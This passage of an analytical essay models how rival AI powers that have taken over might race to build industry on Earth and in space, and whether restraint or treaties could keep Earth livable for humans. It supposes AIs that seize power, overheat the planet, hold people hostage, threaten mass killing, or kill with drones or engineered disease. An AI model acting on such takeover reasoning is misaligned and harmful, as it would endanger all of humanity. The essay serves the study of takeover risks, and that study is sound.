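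Rockets couldn't send up 10 per cent a year. At the 6-degree ceiling, that would take about 15 Starship launches every second and a fifth of the AI power's energy, and the exhaust would put huge amounts of water vapour into the upper atmosphere. Electric launchers would use less energy and burn no fuel. An AI power that kept using rockets would do better to launch a smaller seed and let it multiply.

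### Leaving early or growing first

A ceiling on growth on Earth gives an AI power a reason to leave sooner. Companies already respond this way to much milder limits. In parts of Britain and North America, getting electricity for a new data centre can take five to 15 years, and according to Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026), orbital-computing companies argue that launching servers could be quicker. An AI power that expected to reach a ceiling in seven or eight years could start testing lunar factories well before then. It could then grow fast in space earlier than a power that still had room on Earth.

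Unrestrained industry, however, can launch a larger seed because its economy is larger. Suppose one power stops at 200 times present energy use to keep people alive, while another ignores people and stops at 1,000 times, near the moist-air limit. The second power gets 2.3 more doublings on Earth. If each launches 1 per cent of its industry on reaching its ceiling, the restrained power launches a fifth as much, but sooner.

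Let n be the number of doublings the restrained power gives up on Earth. It leaves earlier by n doubling times on Earth, and its seed then needs n extra doublings in space. Its industry in space is therefore behind by

delay = n × (doubling time in space − doubling time on Earth)

If industry doubles every year in both places, the delay is zero, because the restrained power's smaller, earlier seed has grown to the size of the other power's seed by the time that one launches. If industry doubles every year on Earth but every two years in space, the delay is 2.3 years. If industry grows faster in space, both powers should leave early, and the ceiling on Earth hardly matters.

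This calculation assumes that a power can leave Earth as soon as it reaches its ceiling. If the necessary technology arrives only after both powers have stopped growing on Earth, the restrained power gains nothing by reaching its lower ceiling sooner. It launches a fifth as much as the other power at the same time and ends up 2.3 doublings of space industry behind, or 2.3 years if that industry doubles yearly. If the unrestrained power learned to run industry on an Earth far too hot for people, the gap would widen by several more doublings.

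Christiano's estimate that keeping Earth livable would delay expansion by about a month fits only some of these cases. If the restrained power can leave early, a one-month delay requires each doubling to take at most 13 days longer in space than on Earth. If it can't, industry in space has to double about every 13 days, which is about as fast as Binder's short-lived solar panels could multiply if nothing else limited them. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, and at that speed 2.3 doublings take only 16 days. With yearly doublings, a month is too short unless the power can leave early or launch most of what it builds.

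Even a 2.3-year delay is negligible for a patient power with no rivals, because the power would lose less than a billionth of the galaxies within reach. But if a restrained power had to launch at the same time as an unrestrained one, it would have a fifth as much industry in space for as long as both kept doubling.

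## What changes when AI powers are at war

An AI power without rivals can make up for a delay by growing a little longer, but if it has a rival, the rival may already have taken the resources it was late for. For this reason, Christiano thought in 2023 that conflict between AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If everyone grows a couple of days faster, society as a whole gains hardly any more resources in the long run, but if only one side in a war does, it can gain a much larger share.

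Greenblatt's exception for AIs that race each other and can't coordinate has the same basis. A few AIs could start such a race. In the Redwood Research notes, he points out that if only some AIs wanted to expand fast, the expansion would still happen unless the others fought them or reached an agreement with them.

### What a power loses by being late

Suppose two equal powers will eventually divide everything within reach in proportion to the size of their industry, and one of them is delayed. The table shows what the delayed power would lose if it were alone, using Ord's rate for galaxies receding out of reach, and the share it would get if it had a rival. Without the delay, each power would get 50 per cent.

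| Delay | Loss if alone | Share beside a rival, doubling yearly | Doubling monthly | Doubling weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 part in a trillion | 49.9% | 48.9% | 45% |
| 1 week | 1 part in 300 billion | 49.7% | 46% | 33% |
| 1 month | 1 part in 60 billion | 48.6% | 33% | 5% |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion | 33% | 0.02% | Practically nothing |

Even in the mildest case, a two-day delay with industry doubling yearly, the late power loses a share of its holdings about two billion times larger than it would lose alone, but it still gets almost half of everything. A delay of a couple of days would change the outcome only if industry doubled in weeks or if the two sides were so evenly matched that any small advantage decided the war. A month's delay, Christiano's estimate for keeping Earth livable, causes a serious loss if industry doubles monthly or faster.

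The late power could suffer these losses without any fighting. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, describes how a temporary lead in output could become permanent. If each country claims a share of the solar system equal to its share of the world economy, the leader keeps its advantage even after the others catch up in technology. The paper leaves open whether the first to arrive could take more than its proportional share.

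### How fast a restrained power falls behind

Binder compares two countries that start at the same size and could both grow at 0.8 a year. One reinvests all its output and grows by a factor of e^(0.8 × 2), or about 5, in two years. The other reinvests half and grows by a factor of e^(0.4 × 2), or about 2.2, which leaves it at less than half its rival's size. A growth ceiling can leave a power even further behind. If it stops at the ceiling while its rival doubles four more times, it ends up with a sixteenth of the rival's industry.

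Human governments could face the same disadvantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that an industrial explosion could shift power away from democracies if authoritarian countries reinvest more of their output or are more willing to ignore environmental rules.

Constant upkeep is a milder handicap. A power that spends 5 per cent of its initial output on people stays about 5 per cent smaller than its rival, provided both keep growing at the same steady rate. The gap widens if larger economies grow faster. Forethought models that possibility with

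Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k sets the pace. Suppose one power starts 5 per cent smaller than the other. By the time the larger power has grown tenfold, the smaller one is 34 per cent behind. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, the smaller has a sixth of its output, and when it has grown a thousandfold, about a fiftieth. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only part of an expansion. But if growth does accelerate like this for several doublings, even modest upkeep could lose a war.

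Copying helps a follower, who can take a rival's robot apart and learn how to build it without repeating years of research. Forethought therefore thinks a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Two AI powers at war would presumably make that effort and wouldn't sell each other machines, though each could still spy on the other and study wreckage.

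In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated this contest between two rival blocs, one of which starts three months to two years ahead. Each bloc's technology, use of AI and computing hardware all affect one another. The gap closed in about a fifth of the runs. In 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the head start's length and how quickly investment adjusted, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

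These percentages aren't odds, because Sytsma drew the model's parameters evenly from wide ranges. Over nearly two-thirds of the range for technology, a technological lead reinforces itself, and runs in that part of the range produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. Whether the effect of a small early sacrifice fades or grows therefore depends mostly on whether better AI keeps making AI improve faster, which Sytsma assumes in some runs but not in others.

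### From factories to weapons

According to Binder, war planners funded Leontief's input-output tables to find out how fast industry could produce arms. An automated economy could make weapons without defence workers and would need few soldiers to use them, so the size of its forces would depend more on its industry than on its population.

A small advantage in numbers can decide a battle. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model in which every machine on one side can fire at any machine on the other. If A and B are the numbers of machines and a and b measure how effective each one is, then

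dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle. If the two sides' machines are equally good, the larger side wins with √(A² − B²) machines left. For example, a force of 100 that fights a force of 95 to the end destroys it and has about 31 machines left.

The table applies this to two powers whose forces are proportional to their industry. In the third row, both powers launch their first space factories at the same time, after one has stopped at the 6-degree ceiling and the other has continued nearly to the moist-air limit.

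| What the restrained power did | Its size compared with its rival | Rival's machines left after a fight to the end | How much more effective its machines must be for a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent 5 per cent of initial output on people | 95% | 31% | 1.1 times |
| Gave people half its output for two years | 45% | 89% | 5 times |
| Stopped at the 6-degree ceiling, then launched | 20% | 98% | 25 times |
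| Waited while its rival doubled four times | 6% | 99.8% | 256 times |

In real battles, forces hide, spread out and can't all fire at once. This reduces the advantage of numbers, but it doesn't much help a power that is sixteen times smaller.

Better weapons can make up for smaller numbers. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, cites the Gulf War to show how decisive a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology can be. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and still lost badly. In their interview, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why an economy twice the size of its rival's could have a 30-year advantage in technology, enough for military dominance. Economies have recently taken about that long to double.

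That comparison may not hold for an industrial explosion. Past economies doubled largely because they found better ways to make things, whereas Binder's first doublings come from building more of the same factories. A power that doubled this way would have twice as many drones as its rival, but not better ones. It would gain a lead in quality only if it put the extra industry into research and kept the results secret.

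### When extra industry doesn't help

In a war, building factories first yields more weapons only if the war lasts long enough. In an economy that grows at a rate g when it reinvests everything, each unit of industry produces g units of goods a year after replacing what wears out. A new factory therefore has to run for 1/g years to make as many weapons as could have been built in its place. That takes about 17 months if industry doubles yearly, and about six weeks if it doubles monthly. A power that expected the war to end sooner would do better to build weapons immediately. A limit on new factories would then hardly weaken it, although upkeep would still take output it could have used for arms.

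Defence can also protect the smaller side. An old military rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times as many troops as a well-prepared defender. If that held for machines, a power waiting at a growth ceiling would be safe until its rival had completed about 1.6 more doublings, which would take 19 months at yearly doubling or seven weeks at monthly doubling. But the rule may not hold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that building and using a swarm of drones is currently much cheaper than defending against one.

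Nuclear weapons could protect a power far longer. Even a power with a sixteenth of its rival's industry can deter an attack if some of its warheads would get through and destroy things the rival can't do without, such as its chip factories. Early in the expansion, nearly all of the rival's industry would be on one planet, within range. A highly effective missile defence would remove this protection, and the power with more industry could probably build one first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a power that expected its opponent to get such a defence might strike before the defence was ready.

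Falling behind can therefore cause the war a restrained power hoped to avoid. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth, and the shifts in power it brings, as a cause of war. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* explains why in terms of bargaining. War destroys resources, so both sides would usually prefer some peaceful division of them to fighting. They may still fail to agree on one if they disagree about who would win, or if one of them can't be trusted to keep the deal once it is stronger.

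Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything, and two equal powers each have an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more. Then suppose one power is about to become four times as large as the other, which would raise its chance of winning to 80 per cent. The smaller power could then expect only 16 per cent from a war, and the larger would have no reason to offer it much more. Unless the larger power can commit in advance to a better offer, the smaller one does better by attacking now.

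*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is about conflict between AI systems and people. Two AI powers might understand each other better than an AI and people would, because they might have similar designs and be able to inspect each other's software. That could help them agree on who would win, but one side growing stronger would still be a problem.

### An agreement to hold back

If both powers carry the same burden, neither falls behind. Two equal powers that each spend 5 per cent of their initial output on people are both smaller than they could have been, but still equal. The same is true if both stop at a ceiling. Each power then loses roughly what a lone power would, and even a slight wish to spare humanity might be enough for it to accept that loss.

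However, each power could gain by breaking the agreement. Suppose each power either holds back or races, and let s be the share of everything that a power gets if it races while the other holds back. Let h be the value each power places on an intact Earth, as a fraction of everything the two could own. This setup leaves out the small loss from holding back together.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
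| **A holds back** | Half each, and Earth stays intact | A gets 1 − s, B gets s, Earth is ruined |
| **A races** | A gets s, B gets 1 − s, Earth is ruined | Half each, Earth is ruined |

If B races, A should race too, because the heat from B's industry ruins the planet whatever A does. A would be giving up its share without saving anyone. If B holds back, A should do the same only if

h ≥ s − ½

Suppose nobody responds to the breach until the racing power has doubled four times. It then has 16/17 of everything, or 94 per cent, so both powers would have to value an intact Earth at 44 per cent of all they could own. Few people expect an AI that has taken over to care that much about keeping Earth intact.

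A gains much less from a breach if B responds quickly. If industry doubles yearly and B notices the breach and starts racing a month later, A gets only 51.4 per cent. Both powers can then keep to the agreement if they value Earth at 1.4 per cent or more. If B responds within a day, 0.05 per cent is enough. Faster growth makes the agreement harder to keep: if industry doubles weekly, even a one-day response requires 2.5 per cent.

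A twentieth of a per cent is still far more than the billionth that might be enough for a lone power. If the powers care that little, B would have to not only join the race but also take away what A had gained, for example by destroying the factories A had built in breach of the agreement. If both sides knew this would happen and wouldn't start a wider war, neither could gain from cheating, and a very small preference for keeping Earth intact could be enough.

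People in shelters depend less on cooperation between the powers, because one power can run its own shelters even while the other races to expand. Sheltering a million people would hardly affect the balance of forces, but sheltering all eight billion would cripple a small power at war. So as long as the shelters survive the fighting, rivalry threatens the open Earth and most of its inhabitants more than it threatens the survival of the species.

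### Whether the agreement could last

Industrial heat is hard to hide, because satellites can detect it in infrared light. A power that exceeded the 6-degree ceiling by 1 per cent would give off an extra 40 terawatts, twice as much as humanity now uses. It might pump some of that heat into the deep ocean, but it would still need power plants and factories large enough for its rival to see. An agreement about heat should be much easier to check than one about software or the number of drones in a warehouse.

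Treaties are harder to enforce when AI powers are at war. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI might let two countries verifiably constrain their automated armies to obey a treaty, or hand enforcement to a third party, which the paper calls a "treaty bot". Nobody has built such a system, and each power would want to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with it.

Whether two powers would agree to limit their growth also depends on the terms. Suppose one is twice as large as the other and both agree to stop at the same size. The larger power reaches the limit first, and the smaller one catches up after one more doubling. The larger power would probably refuse those terms, though it might accept a limit twice as high as its rival's. The powers would also have to divide the upkeep of humans in proportion to their size, since supporting four billion people each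 would be twice as great a burden for the smaller power.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that agreements to limit fighting need focal points, which are obvious limits, such as national borders, that each side expects the other to respect. A ban on all industry on Earth would be an obvious limit, but neither AI power could accept it before it had industry in space. Until then, they would have to agree on a number, and Freitas's limit of 50 times present energy use is no more obvious than a limit of 200 times.

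Binder is pessimistic about restraint of any kind. A Forethought interview page lists why competition makes low-growth restraint unstable as one of its topics, and Binder's article on the industrial explosion argues that it does. If the United States gave up automated industry and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. If both gave it up, they would still have to stop every other country from building the robots, and the temptation to build them would never fade.

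The argument is strong when many parties could break the agreement. If one of ten equal powers races through four doublings while the other nine hold back, its share rises from 10 per cent to 64 per cent. The argument is weaker for two AI powers that already control most of the world's industry and could jointly stop anyone else from racing. They would also give up much less than Binder's countries, since they could keep growing below the ceiling and then in space. They would be less tempted to overheat Earth once most of their industry was elsewhere, so the agreement might need to last only years or decades.

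But it would have to work from the beginning. Sytsma tested what a follower could do after the leader's income had reached five times its own. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, the strongest package of restrictions on the leader prevented it in 93 per cent when technology didn't improve itself, but in only 12 per cent when it did. Starting earlier raised that to only about a quarter. A power that discovered a breach late might have no peaceful way to restore the balance.

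Fear of setting a precedent might also discourage powers from crushing weaker ones. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal wealth, of whom 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer a rule that nobody gets left behind. Forethought doubts this fear would be enough, because a bloc with a common ideology might trust its own members. AI powers could likewise agree never to do to each other what they did to humans. They might even negotiate a stable peace under which they divided up Earth and ruined it. Human survival would then depend on whether the powers cared about people at all.

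### Leads large enough for mercy

A power with a big enough lead can hold back without an agreement. If it is L times as large as its rival and needs to stay M times as large to be safe, the number of doublings it can afford to miss is

log₂(L / M)

Suppose the leading AI power needs to stay three times as large as its rival. If both double in size every year and the leader has a two-year head start, it is four times as large and can pause for only about five months. If it is sixteen times as large, it can miss 2.4 doublings, just enough to stop at the 6-degree ceiling while its rival grows nearly to the moist-air limit. But the rival's heat would then ruin Earth anyway, so the leader would also have to use its lead to stop the rival. After that it would have no rival, and sparing humanity would again require very little of what it could eventually own.

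Soares doubts that long fights over resources would happen. In his reply to Christiano, he suggested that they disagree about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If one AI can quickly get far enough ahead to disable all the others, the war ends before any of them has time to outgrow its rivals, and Christiano's argument has little force. A quick end to the war would be good for people only if the winner cared about them at least slightly.

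Industry alone probably couldn't give a small power such a quick victory. Forethought considers a company that owns $1 trillion of physical capital while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. The company would have to double its capital nine times to overtake everyone else, or once a month to do so in nine months. Forethought originally thought growth that fast was unlikely immediately after AI matched human abilities, but later judged it more plausible if AI had first rapidly improved its own software.

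An AI might also win without having the largest industry, by breaking into its rivals' computers or inventing a weapon they couldn't counter. Soares's view is therefore plausible if one AI is far more capable than the others when the conflict begins. Christiano's is more plausible if several are about equally capable, especially if each has nuclear weapons or other defences that prevent a quick victory but not an industrial race.

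### Deaths from growth and deaths from fighting

Greenblatt counts deaths from industrial expansion separately from deaths in the takeover itself, and the same distinction applies to a war between AI powers. The timing argument covers people who die because a power trying to keep up with a rival refuses to limit the heat it produces, takes the farmland or stops supplying food, but not people who die in attacks.

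Killing people with weapons takes few resources at any stage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. An engineered disease might take even fewer resources. Greenblatt notes that having more rogue AIs makes it more likely that one of them would benefit from something like a pandemic. Christiano thinks weak AIs might also carry out threats to make people back down.

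A power's concern for people could make them targets. If one side would give up territory to save a billion lives and the other wouldn't, the second side gains by threatening to kill them. Such a threat would be useless if neither power cared about humans.

Some wartime incentives favour keeping people alive. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might need human allies for a while, and it might still need human workers. It would have much less reason to protect people who worked for its rival.

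The length of the war affects whether fighting or industrial growth is the greater danger to humans. If industry doubles every year, growth hardly matters in a war of a few weeks, and nearly all the deaths come from weapons, hunger and the collapse of services. In a ten-year war, the powers could complete ten doublings and make Earth uninhabitable without targeting people. A long arms race with no fighting could do the same.

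### The same war in a settled solar system

Powers that fought after settling the solar system would have far less to gain from ruining Earth. Suppose ruining the planet would let a power run five times as much industry there. If the power has as much industry in space as on Earth, its total industry triples. If it has a thousand times as much in space, the total rises by only 0.4 per cent.

At the end of the expansion, two equal powers might each control half the Sun's output. All the sunlight reaching Earth would then add about a billionth to what either had. A power still doubling every year would grow by that much in a twenty-fifth of a second. So a limit on heat or land use on Earth couldn't plausibly decide a war between them.

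Some pressure would remain while the powers were dividing up the solar system. A power that launched a fifth as much industry as its rival might get only a sixth of the territory, so the last few doublings of industry on Earth could matter a great deal. The pressure would last longer if space industry relied on chips from Earth, because limiting chip factories on Earth would then slow growth everywhere.

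Earth could have military value even when its energy no longer mattered. A power might hide weapons there. It might also suspect its rival of doing so and decide that inspecting a whole planet would take too long. Either power might hold the inhabitants hostage if its rival cared about them. Neutral status could help, but only if both sides could check that the planet was unarmed.

Weapons would be much more powerful by then. Heating and evaporating all of Earth's seawater takes about as much energy as the Sun puts out in ten seconds. A power that controlled half the Sun's output could deliver that much energy in about 20 seconds if it could aim all of that output at Earth.
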